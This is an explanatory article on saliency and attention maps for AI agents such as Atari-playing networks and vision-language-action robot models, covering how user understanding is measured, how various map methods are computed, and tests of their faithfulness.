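# Do saliency maps help people understand AI agents, and does expertise matter?

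## What a saliency map of an AI agent shows, and how understanding is measured

A saliency map is an image that marks how much each part of an AI system's input affects its output. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers, neural networks that give a picture a label such as "dog", and later for agents, AI systems that choose a series of actions in an environment such as a game or a road. The map can be laid over video of the agent at work as a coloured glow that is brighter where the picture has more effect on the agent's choice. Researchers hope that people who watch this overlay will learn how the agent works, predict what it will do, and notice when it succeeds for the wrong reasons. Experiments have had mixed results, partly because researchers have measured understanding in different ways.

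### An agent that plays Pacman

Many of the experiments use *Ms. Pacman*, a maze game for the Atari 2600 console that researchers usually call Pacman. The player steers Pacman past four ghosts and eats pellets worth 10 points each. A power pill is worth 50 points and turns the ghosts blue for a while, so Pacman can eat them for 200, 400, 800 and then 1,600 points. A passing cherry is worth 100.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, trained three agents to play it. At each step the agent's input is the last four frames of the screen, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. One frame would show where a ghost is; four in a row also show which way it is moving. The agent then picks one of nine joystick actions and repeats it for four frames before it picks again. The rule that turns frames into actions is the agent's policy. Here it rests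 on a neural network that computes a Q-value for every action, an estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking that action now. For a state $s$ (the situation on the screen) and an action $a$,

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, usually the points scored, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a pellet 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its value. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for almost nothing. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

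Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made saliency maps by painting out one object at a time. For example, if Pacman was at a junction with a cherry to the left and a row of pellets below, they covered the cherry with the background colour, ran the network again, and recorded how much the Q-value of the chosen action changed. (A deliberate change to the input like this is called a perturbation.) If the Q-value fell, the cherry had counted in favour of the action; if it rose, the cherry had counted against it. Repeating this for every object gives a map in which each object's shading shows its effect. Huber and colleagues instead traced the output back through the network's layers and added the result to the green channel of the picture, so that the most relevant pixels glowed green.

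Each saliency map describes one output at one moment. If the overlay marks a ghost in green, the viewer can tell that the ghost mattered to the choice, but not whether the policy was steering Pacman away from the ghost or after it.

### Three things called saliency or attention

In the study of human vision, "saliency" refers to whatever catches the eye. The classic Itti-Koch model estimates it from colour, orientation and brightness alone. People doing a task also look elsewhere. *Atari-HEAD* (2019), a set of eye-tracking recordings from people playing 20 Atari games including *Ms. Pacman*, can be used to compare the model's estimates with where players look. Even gaze doesn't show all the information a player uses. In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), predicted gaze in *Ms. Pacman* stayed mostly around Pacman and a few opponents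 or collectibles, while a map of the information behind the players' decisions also included other critical objects nearby.

A saliency map of an agent shows what the model's output depends on, which can differ from where a person would look. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained agents on six Atari games and correlated the agents' saliency maps with the predicted gaze of expert players, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training raised the correlation from 0.17 to 0.32, and the trained agents' maps resembled gaze more than they resembled a map of eye-catching features. A correlation of 0.32 is still low, so a viewer who assumes that the agent relies on whatever a good player would look at will often be wrong.

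"Attention" also has a technical meaning. Many recent neural networks contain attention layers, which compute weights that set how much information each part of the input contributes to the next stage of processing. An attention map is an image of those weights. Producing one takes almost no extra computation, because the network already computes the weights, but a large weight does not prove that the output depends on that part of the input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two experiments from 2019 that showed this. Jain and Wallace found very different sets of weights that led to identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing inputs with high weights often changed little, while removing inputs with low weights sometimes made the result much worse. Engineers still widely use attention maps for debugging, according to *In Transformer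 We Trust?* (2026).

In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared attention maps with maps made by masking parts of the image. They used a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered irrelevant parts of the scene and checked whether each kind of map changed in step with the robot's actions. Depending on the alteration, the correlation was 0.64 to 0.78 for masking maps and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention maps. So attention weights carry some information about what drives the robot, but less than masking does.

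Huber's Pacman agents have no attention layers, so saying that they "attend to" something is a loose way of saying that they depend on it. Viewers are seldom told this. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) introduced saliency maps to its participants as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is easy to grasp, but it encourages people to read the map like a human gaze and infer that the agent recognises the object and has a reason for looking at it.

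### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

A person can usually check an image classifier's decision about a single picture, but a Pacman agent's next move can't be checked this way. As Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, agents learn to maximise reward over a whole game, so a move that looks odd may bring more reward later. They trained four Pacman agents with different goals: to eat dots, to eat power pills and ghosts, to stay alive, and to lose a life as fast as possible. A step away from a ghost would fit at least two of these goals, so even an accurate explanation of that step would not be enough to identify the agent's goal.

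Delayed rewards make a saliency map harder to interpret. Eating the power pill earns 50 points, but it can also lead to eating four ghosts worth 3,000 points, which the agent has not yet earned in the frame that the overlay colours. The map also depends on how much weight training gave to later rewards, which is set by $\gamma$. In *Breakout*, a game of bouncing a ball against a wall of bricks, Guo and colleagues found that saliency was mostly on the ball for agents trained with $\gamma = 0.9$, but on the counter of remaining lives, which human players rarely look at, for those trained with $\gamma = 0.9999$.

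Researchers distinguish local explanations, which concern one decision, from global explanations, which concern the whole policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) adds a level between them, which concerns a particular sequence of actions. A saliency map is a local explanation. A video of saliency maps gives viewers many local explanations, from which they must infer the agent's strategy themselves.

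A strategy summary, which is a short set of clips showing the agent in important situations, may ease that work. Huber and colleagues picked moments where the highest Q-value was far above the second highest, because the choice of action makes the most difference there, and showed each moment with ten steps of play before and after. A summary with a saliency overlay combines a global explanation with a local one, so an experiment has to vary the clips and the overlay separately to show which helped.

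### How researchers measure understanding

If a saliency map helps a viewer, it does so by improving their mental model, which is their own understanding of how the agent works, whether right or wrong. Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from tasks. The common tasks require different things of participants.

| Measure | What the viewer does | Standard for a right answer |
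|---|---|---|
| Action prediction | Says what the agent will do next | The agent's actual next action |
| Strategy description | Says what the agent pursues and what it relies on, in words or from a list | The agent's training goal, or a scoring key that researchers wrote |
| Agent choice | Picks the better of two agents | Their results on a stated criterion |
| Fault finding | Says what is wrong with an agent, or where it will fail | A flaw that the researchers know about |
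| Self-rating | Rates their own understanding, confidence or satisfaction | None |

Action prediction is the measure with the clearest right answer. Iyer and colleagues used the junction with the cherry in a prediction test. Among viewers who saw plain screenshots, 75% expected Pacman to turn left for the cherry. Among those who saw saliency maps instead, 60% expected it to continue down towards the pellets, which it did. Expecting a left turn made sense given the game, but it was wrong about this agent. People can also predict correctly without understanding the agent, since a Pacman halfway along a corridor has few places to go.

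Asking people to describe an agent's strategy comes closer to what most people mean by understanding, but scoring the answers takes more judgement. Anderson and colleagues asked participants to write down how the agent made its decisions, then gave 25% for each of four basic ideas, with small additions for subtler points and deductions for errors. Huber and colleagues had people describe each agent's strategy and select up to three objects that mattered most to it. Towers and colleagues had people pick the agent's goal from a list of four instead of writing free text.

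Studies that ask people to choose the better of two agents have to define "better". Huber and colleagues asked participants which agent they would want to play on their behalf, and paid a bonus for choosing the higher scorer. A later study with Huber as first author, *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), shows that which agent is better can depend on the criterion. One of its Pacman agents, trained to avoid ghosts, survived for about 6,490 steps on average but scored 944 points. Another, which hunted blue ghosts, survived for 708 steps but scored 2,036 points. A viewer who prefers the first agent because it survives longer may still have understood both perfectly.

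Fault finding is a more specific test of understanding. The fault is often reliance on a spurious cue, an input feature that correlates with success in training but is irrelevant to the real task. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus and colleagues showed people a *Breakout* agent that relied on "hint" pixels. They asked participants which of two agents had the more robust strategy and what each agent used to make decisions. In plain video, the faulty agent could look like one that followed the ball.

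Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect and the weakest. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people were about as satisfied with placebic explanations, which sound relevant but contain nothing usable, as with explanations they could act on. Only the usable ones raised their puzzle scores. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) likewise found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test performance. Neither result concerns saliency maps, but Towers and colleagues found that self-ratings were a poor guide to performance with them too. Their participants chose among the four Pacman goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When people using a saliency map said they were confident or very confident, they were right 24% of the time. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore urge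 researchers to test what people can do with an explanation.

Even objective measures of understanding can give conflicting results. Anderson and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four quarters of the map, and had 124 people follow it through 14 decisions. Participants saw saliency maps, reward bars (a chart that splits the predicted future reward of each action into named types), both, or neither. At the end, those who had seen both described the agent significantly better than those who had seen neither. Yet at three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted the agent's move worst, and the group with neither predicted it best. One participant without explanations predicted a move correctly by picking the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both considered the agent's own health, then whether the targets were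 friends or enemies, then the enemies' health, and chose wrongly.

The same split could occur in Pacman. A viewer may understand that an agent prioritizes power pills but not know which of two equal routes it will take to the next one. Another may predict every turn in a corridor without knowing the agent's goal.

### AI expertise and domain expertise

Viewers also differ in what they know. AI expertise, meaning training or work experience in machine learning, should help a person see that a saliency map shows what a number inside the network is sensitive to, and that the map may be wrong. Domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the task itself, whether Pacman, chess or radiology, should help a person see when the highlighted object is the wrong one.

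People often have domain expertise without AI expertise. Anderson and colleagues excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, yet 97 of their 124 participants had at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games. These 97 had some domain expertise but no formal training in AI. The reverse is just as common. An engineer who trains chess networks but barely plays chess can explain how a saliency map was produced and still miss that the rook it highlights is irrelevant to the position.

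Studies measure both kinds of expertise loosely. Huber and colleagues asked about them separately, and 104 of their 133 participants reported some experience with AI. That experience included knowing AI from the media for 78 people and doing research on AI-related topics for 14. Most participants had last played Pacman more than five years before, and everyone had to play a practice game and pass a quiz on the rules before starting. The quiz made the results easier to interpret but narrowed any difference that knowledge of the game might have made. Domain expertise does not always help, either. The people who expected Pacman to go for the cherry were misled by what they knew about the game.

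### What different kinds of evidence can show

Some experiments without viewers test faithfulness, which is how accurately a map shows what the model's output depends on. They change the input or the network and check whether the map and the behaviour respond as they should. Such tests are needed because researchers have long inferred explanations from the map alone. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collects examples from earlier papers, including the claim that a Pacman agent's map picks out the last pellet and that Pacman "therefore" moves towards it. Moving the pellet would test that claim. Even a faithful map may be useless to a person, though, and finding out whether it helps requires experiments with people.

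Few such experiments exist. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining agents of this kind, of which 16 included a user study. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and use small networks that play simple games. They compare people who see an overlay with people who do not, which can show whether the overlay improves performance on a given task. If it does not, researchers cannot tell from that result alone whether the map was unfaithful, the video was too hard to follow, or no local explanation could have helped with the task. Studies of image classifiers help separate these possibilities because still images involve neither motion nor long-term strategy. Comparisons between experts and novices need more caution. Researchers can randomly assign people to see an overlay, but they cannot randomly assign expertise, such as years of experience reading X-rays, so a difference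 between the groups may have other causes.

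## How the maps are computed

To draw a saliency map, a researcher must choose one of the network's outputs and a way to measure how each part of the frame affects it. The output may be the Q-value of the chosen action, the scores of all the actions, or an estimate of how good the situation is. The researcher may measure the effect by brightening one pixel very slightly, blurring a patch, or removing a ghost. Two maps of the same frame can therefore look quite different even if the code for both is correct.

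### Gradient maps

A gradient map shows how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. Researchers drew such maps for image classifiers before they tried them on Atari agents, as Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues recount in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019). For the Q-value of an action $a$ in the current frame $s_0$, the value of the map at pixel $p$ is

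$$w_p = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s_p}\right|_{s_0}$$

Iyer and colleagues explain this as a straight-line approximation. Close to the current frame, the Q-value is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, where $w_p$ is the weight of pixel $p$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all the weights in one backward pass through the network. For Huber's Pacman agents, that is 28,224 weights, one for each pixel of the four input frames.

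Gradient maps of agents often look like scattered specks. When Iyer and colleagues drew one for a Pacman agent that was about to turn right, they could make out a vague region but not which objects mattered. Greydanus and colleagues argue that the problem is the kind of change a gradient describes. Ghosts in the game move, vanish or turn blue, but they never become 1% brighter at a single pixel, so the gradient describes the network's response to pictures that the game never produces. Neighbouring pixels of the same ghost can get large weights with opposite signs. The whole ghost can also get weights near zero if the network responds strongly to its presence but hardly at all to its exact shade. Small objects make the maps even harder to read. In *Breakout*, the ball covers only a pixel or two of the shrunken frame, so a few stray specks elsewhere are enough to make it hard to pick out.

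One remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the frame and averages their gradient maps, which cancels some of the specks. Another, Grad-CAM, produces a smoother map with less fine detail. It uses a late convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. Gradients are used to find which filters matter for the output, and the map shows where those filters responded.

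### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues replaced the tiny change with a visible one. Their agents' network has two kinds of output. One is a set of logits, raw scores for the actions, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. The other is a value estimate, $V$, of the future reward from the current situation. To find out how much the policy depends on the area around a point $(i,j)$, they mixed the frame $I_t$ with a blurred copy of itself, $B_t$. Pixel $p$ of the altered frame is

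$$I'_t(p) = (1 - m_p)\,I_t(p) + m_p\,B_t(p)$$

where $m_p$ is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. The picture is therefore blurred at that point and sharp elsewhere. A simpler method would be to cover the patch with a grey square, but the square adds edges and a colour of its own, to which the network may respond. Blurring the ball mainly makes its position less certain.

They then ran the network on the altered frame and scored the patch as half the squared change in the logits $\pi_u$:

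$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to now and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the latest frame blurred at $(i,j)$. Repeating this at every fifth pixel across and down an 80-by-80 frame takes 256 runs. They enlarged the resulting grid of scores to the size of the screen and usually drew it in blue.

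Suppose an agent playing *Breakout* can move left, stay put or move right, with logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for these actions. Softmax turns these logits into a 79% probability of moving left. Three patches might have the following scores.

| Blurred patch | New logits | Half the sum of squared changes | Probability of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.8, 0.9, −0.7 | ½ (1.44 + 0.16 + 0.09) = 0.845 | 43% |
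| Background | 1.9, 0.5, −1.0 | ½ (0.01) = 0.005 | 77% |
| Lives counter | 3.0, 1.5, 0.0 | ½ (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5 | 79% |

The ball's high score is appropriate, because the agent would slightly favor staying put if the ball were blurred. The background's low score is also appropriate. But the lives counter gets the highest score of the three, even though blurring it doesn't affect the agent's choice. Blurring it adds 1 to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Squaring also removes the sign of each change, so the map can't show whether the ball made the agent more or less likely to move left.

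A second map, drawn in red, uses the value estimate instead:

$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\right)^2$$

If blurring a patch lowers the estimate from 5 to 4, the patch scores 0.5. This red map shows which patches affect the agent's estimate of how well it will do, and it often highlights different places from the blue map. When the *Space Invaders* agent started to aim at a new alien, the blue map highlighted that alien while the red map still highlighted one the agent had just shot. In *Breakout*, an agent can tunnel through the side of the brick wall so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The red map lit up at the far left of the wall as the agent began to tunnel there, and stayed lit for about 70 frames.

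The method blurs only the latest frame, so neither map covers the information the network carries over from earlier frames through its recurrent layer. In *Pong*, the blue map showed almost nothing but the agent's own paddle while the ball was approaching. Greydanus and colleagues attributed this to the ball's fully predictable path, which the agent hardly needs to check in each frame. A viewer could easily conclude that the agent ignores the ball, when it may be relying on stored information about where the ball was a moment ago.

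### Counting only what bears on the chosen action

The problem with the lives counter also arises in chess. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) discusses a position in which the chess program Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in it. But removing White's queen makes all of White's moves worse, so methods that measure the total change in the outputs mark it as important. They can also mark a black pawn on c6, because removing that pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive.

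Puri and colleagues designed a score called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to leave out both pieces. It starts with the Q-values of all the actions and turns them into relative preferences with softmax. For the chosen action $\hat a$, one of $n$ possible actions,

$$P = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{e^{Q(s,a_1)} + \dots + e^{Q(s,a_n)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P - P'$$

where $P'$ is the same fraction worked out after the change to the input. If removing a piece lowers every Q-value equally, as with the white queen, $\Delta p$ is zero. This is the "specific" part. For the "relevant" part, the method leaves out the chosen action, computes the relative preferences among the remaining ones before and after the change, and measures how far apart they are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The final score combines the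 two parts:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

$S$ is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, which is low whenever either of them is low.

If the three numbers in the *Breakout* example are Q-values, the lives counter now scores 0, because $\Delta p = 0$. For the ball, $\Delta p$ is 0.36. The preference between the other two actions hardly changes, so $K$ is almost exactly 1 and the ball's score is 0.53.

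The correction for irrelevant features can be weak, however. Suppose that blurring a patch, like blurring the black pawn, improves only an alternative action, raising the Q-value of staying put from 0.5 to 2.5. Then $\Delta p$ is 0.42 and $K$ is 0.90, for a score of 0.57, slightly more than the ball's. $K$ could not fall below 0.83 in this example, however high that Q-value rose, because there are only two alternatives and staying put was already the better one. In a chess position with 30 equally good alternatives, $K$ could fall to 0.23 if one of them became far better than the rest. SARFA therefore suits chess better than a game with three actions. Its scores also depend on the units of reward, so dividing every reward by 10 would change them without changing which policy is best.

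SARFA works with any way of altering the input. Puri and colleagues removed pieces in chess and blurred patches in Atari games, and they also tested whether the maps helped chess players solve puzzles. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared SARFA with four other methods that alter the input in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. All the others regularly highlighted the score display at the edge of the screen, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. The display is a good indicator of how well the game is going, which affects the Q-values of all the actions, but it helps little in choosing between left and right.

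### Parts that matter only together

Changing one patch at a time can miss objects that matter together. If two ghosts block a corridor, covering either one leaves the corridor blocked, so the agent still turns away and both ghosts may score close to zero.

Two general-purpose methods in the benchmark by Huber, Limmer and André cover many parts of the frame at once. RISE hides random areas of the frame with thousands of different masks and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible. LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, deletes different combinations of them, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which patches remain. The map shows the weight of each patch in that sum.

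Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, instead trained a second network, called VisionMask, to draw the maps. It takes a frame and produces one map for each action the agent could take. During training, they built two frames from each map, one that kept the highlighted pixels and replaced the rest with background, and one that did the opposite. They rewarded VisionMask when the agent chose the right action from the first frame and had no preference among actions given the second. They also penalized large highlighted areas, because otherwise VisionMask could succeed by highlighting the whole frame.

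A VisionMask map shows a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the agent's action, while a blur map shows pixels that would change the output if blurred. In the blocked corridor, VisionMask might highlight only one of the ghosts, because one is enough to make the agent turn away. VisionMask must be retrained for every new agent.

### Removing or altering whole objects

Blurring produces a patchy glow, and the viewer has to decide which object it belongs to. Iyer and colleagues avoided this by painting out whole objects, such as the cherry at the junction. To find the objects, their program slid a small reference picture of each kind across the screen and recorded where it matched. The score of an object $o$ is

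$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s_o$ is the frame without that object. Unlike the blur score, $w_o$ keeps its sign. They put the cost at two runs of the network per object, which is cheap in a game with a dozen objects on screen. The method has the limitation that someone must supply the reference pictures. If an agent relied on the score display or on a stray mark in the corner, and nobody had listed it as an object, the map would leave it out.

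Anderson and colleagues altered objects as well as removing them. The input to their strategy-game agent was a stack of seven 40-by-40 grids, which recorded properties such as each object's health and whether it was a friend or an enemy, so they could change one property at a time. They removed tanks, turned friends into enemies and the reverse, swapped big objects for small ones, swapped cities for forts, and changed health by 30%. Each kind of change had its own map, which showed how much that particular change affected the agent's estimate. For example, a bright fort on the friend-or-enemy map means that the estimate would be very different if the fort were on the other side.

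The agent had a separate network for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts, and each network gave a Q-value for every possible attack. With four possible attacks, six reward types and five kinds of change, a single decision could have up to 120 maps. To make brightness comparable across maps, the researchers divided each map by the largest value for its type over 16,855 games.

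### Tracing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the Q-value of the chosen action among the pixels without altering the frame. It starts at the output, where the relevance equals the Q-value, and works back one layer at a time to the pixels. At each step, every neuron distributes its relevance among the neurons that fed into it. The total relevance stays the same at every layer.

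LRP has several variants, which differ in how a neuron shares out its relevance. Under the z⁺-rule, each input neuron gets a share in proportion to its positive contribution. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and the connection from $j$ to $k$ has weight $w_{jk}$, then

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^+}\, R_k$$

where the small plus sign means that negative numbers count as zero. Take a neuron with relevance 10 and three inputs that contribute 6, 3 and −1. The first two inputs get 6.7 and 3.3. The third, which worked against the neuron, gets nothing.

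In Pacman, a map made with the z⁺-rule highlighted nearly every object on the screen. Huber and colleagues therefore used a stricter version, the argmax rule, which passes all of a neuron's relevance to the input that contributed most. In the example, the first input gets 10 and the others get nothing. Their network has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the previous layer. They applied the argmax rule only between the convolutional layers. They kept the z⁺-rule for the fully connected layers and for the last step back to the pixels, where the argmax rule would have left only a few isolated dots. The resulting map was concentrated around Pacman. Each decision produces four maps, one for each input frame.

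The stricter rule makes the map easier to read by discarding smaller but real contributions. If a ghost contributed 6 and a power pill 5.9, the pill could disappear from the map. Both rules also leave out evidence against the action, and Huber and colleagues report that their maps do not discriminate well between actions. A viewer can see what contributed to the Q-value for turning left, but not why the agent preferred turning left over turning right.

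Researchers still use LRP on agents. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) chose it as their main method because its maps are sharp and take less computation than those that need many altered frames. They added up the relevance of all the pixels in each object and averaged the totals over 50 frames. This gave them one number for each object, such as the ball or the paddle, which they could track during training. They repeated the key analyses with gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps, since different methods can disagree.

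### Attention maps

An attention layer usually computes its weights by comparing lists of numbers. The part of the network that gathers information has a list called a query, $q$, and each patch $j$ of the picture has a list called a key, $k_j$. The weight on patch $j$ is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp\left(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. The weights add up to 1, so a patch can become brighter simply because another patch has become less important.

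Most early Atari agents had no attention layer, so researchers who wanted attention maps had to add one. Nikulin and colleagues added a module after the convolutional layers that multiplies the information from each position by a learned weight. The agent scored about as well as before. In *Ms. Pacman*, for example, it averaged 5,421 points with the module and 4,874 without it. The maps were blurry because each position at that stage of the standard Atari network combines information from a block of 36 by 36 pixels, nearly half the width of the frame. A redesigned network with smaller blocks gave sharper maps but scored lower. Nikulin and colleagues also listed nine earlier agents of this kind, which used five different methods to turn the weights into a picture. Some of the papers did not fully specify their method.

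Many robots now run on vision-language-action models. These are transformers, which are networks built mainly from attention layers. The model divides the camera image into patches and represents each patch, each piece of the instruction and each part of the planned movement as a token, a list of numbers that the layers update. To draw a map, researchers usually take the attention weights from the action tokens to the image patches. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called heads, and there are many layers and several action tokens, so researchers have to choose which weights to show.

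Recent papers make very different choices:

- *One layer.* *World-to-Wrist* (2026) shows the last of 36 layers, at a single moment. It warns that brightness is only relative within one picture, so viewers should not compare it between cameras or moments.
- *An average, minus the usual pattern.* *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) averages over heads, layers, 16 action tokens and the ten steps in which the model refines a movement. It then subtracts the policy's mean map over 100 reference frames, keeps only what is above that mean, and brightens the weaker values. An object that the policy always attends to can vanish from such a map.
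- *Attention combined with gradients.* *LaST-R1* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to the attention from action tokens to image patches.

The choice of tokens can change what a viewer would conclude, even though a map from any of them could be captioned "what the robot attends to". In *LiLa-WAM* (2026), one group of tokens attended mostly to the objects in the task, while the action tokens attended more to the robot's arm and gripper. When the robot had to put a small fan on a pad, a layer-by-layer view showed that the action tokens concentrated on the fan and the other group attended more to the pad.

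Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, drew such maps for two robot models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, on simulated household tasks. When the instruction was to turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it, π0.5's attention moved from the stove to the pot as the task went on. They also found that image information can reach OpenVLA's action tokens by a route these maps leave out. When they blocked all attention from action tokens to the image, π0.5 failed almost every task, but OpenVLA still completed 44% of the tasks in one set, down from 75.5%. In OpenVLA, the tokens of the written prompt come after the image and can absorb information from it, which the action tokens can then read from the prompt. The attention weights for that last step fall on words, so an overlay on the camera image doesn't show them.

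Some developers now train the attention itself. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trained a robot policy to match its attention to human gaze, and the maps became sharper and centred on the objects in the task. *ActGaze* (2026) adds a separate part to the network that predicts which patches, across all the cameras, matter for the next movement. Maps like these are likely to look sensible to people because the training rewarded something close to that, so a tidy map is weaker evidence about how the policy works.

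To click on a button, an agent that operates a computer has to find it in a screenshot, and several recent systems use attention to do so. *GUI-Actor* (2025) adds a special token whose attention over the patches of the screenshot marks candidate places to click, and a second component picks among them. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) trains the model's existing attention for the same purpose. *V2P* (2025) overlays the attention on the screenshot, from blue for low to red for high, for instructions such as closing a particular browser tab.

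In these systems the agent uses the map to choose where to click, so the map is a good guide to the location of the click but a much weaker guide to the reason for it. If an agent clicks "Delete" instead of "Archive", the map will highlight "Delete", which the viewer already knows the agent clicked. The cause may be the wording of the instruction or something the agent read three screens earlier, neither of which is in the screenshot.

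### Cost, access and what each map leaves out

| Map | Computation for one frame | Access needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One pass forwards and one back | The network's weights | Effects of large changes, such as an object vanishing |
| Blurred patches | One run per patch | Logits or value estimate | Whether a patch counted for or against the action; patches that matter only together |
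| SARFA | One run per patch or piece | Q-values of all actions | Evidence against the action; how good the situation is |
| Object removal | Up to two runs per object | Q-values and a list of objects | Anything not on the list |
| VisionMask | One run, after training for each agent | Gradients through the agent during training | Inputs that the action could do without |
| LRP with the argmax rule | One pass forwards and one back | Weights and activations | Smaller contributions; evidence against the action |
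| Attention | Almost none | Attention weights | Indirect routes; how the network uses the information |

The differences in computing time matter most for video. On the single graphics card that Huber, Limmer and André used, covering an Atari frame with black one pixel at a time took about 11 seconds, and patches two pixels wide took 2.8. Blurring took about 23 seconds for circles with a radius of one pixel, but only 0.3 seconds at a radius of ten. An agent that acts every fourth frame makes 900 decisions in a minute of play at 60 frames a second. At three seconds per map, mapping every decision takes 45 minutes. Larger patches take less time but merge neighbouring objects, so the map may highlight a ghost and the pellet beside it as one region.

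Limited access to an agent can rule out some methods. Saulières distinguishes model-specific methods, which depend on a particular type of policy, from model-agnostic ones, which treat the agent as a black box. Blur maps and SARFA are usually described as model-agnostic because they need only the agent's inputs and outputs, but those outputs must include numerical scores. An agent that runs on a company's servers may return only its action. A researcher can still blur the ball and see whether the action changes, but this gives only a yes or no for each patch.

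## Tests of whether the maps report what the agent uses

A viewer can read a saliency map correctly and still learn something false if the map is wrong. If a clear map marks a ghost when the agent was responding to the score display, people may end up more confident and less accurate than they would be with no map. Tests of faithfulness, which need no viewers, should come before user studies, because a study can show that a map convinced people without showing that what they came to believe is true.

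### From a bright patch to a claim about the agent

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on saliency maps. The claims came from 11 papers in a set of 90. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. They gave further evidence for only three claims. For one, they collected more maps from more runs of the game. For the other two, they altered the game. For example, they put an extra pellet beside a route that a Pacman agent had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it, which supported their suspicion that it had memorised the route.

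Some of the claims were untestable. For example, it is hard to think of an observation that would count against the claim that an agent playing a submarine game had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend stating claims in a standard form with three parts: which objects are bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what it does as a result. One claim in this form is "enemies are bright, so the agent has learned to identify enemies close to it, and so it avoids them." Someone can test this by moving an enemy closer to the agent and checking whether the map gets brighter there, as it should if the claim is right.

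The researchers tested such predictions by changing the state of the game rather than editing the image. Blurring or painting out part of a frame can produce pictures that the game would never draw, and the network's response to those may mean little. They used Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object and let the game draw a normal frame. The change also has to be narrow, because moving the player, for instance, alters its distance from everything else at the same time.

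### Moving the enemies

The main experiments used *Amidar*, a Pacman-like game in which the player has to cover all the passages of a maze while avoiding enemies. While watching the maps, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies near the player were brighter than distant ones. They recorded 1,000 frames and measured each of the five enemies' brightness and distance from the player. If the impression was right, the correlation between distance and brightness should have been clearly negative. For maps made by removing objects, it ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. They then moved bright enemies closer to the player or farther away and drew the maps again. The correlations were now between −0.06 and 0.04, so distance had almost no effect on brightness.

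In the blur maps of recorded play, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness was between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies, so nearer enemies were slightly brighter. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation weakened to −0.13 for one enemy and was not significant for the other four. Much of the original pattern probably came from something that tends to accompany closeness, such as the part of the maze where the player meets enemies. Someone watching an overlay sees only the recorded play, so they can't tell whether closeness itself makes an enemy brighter.

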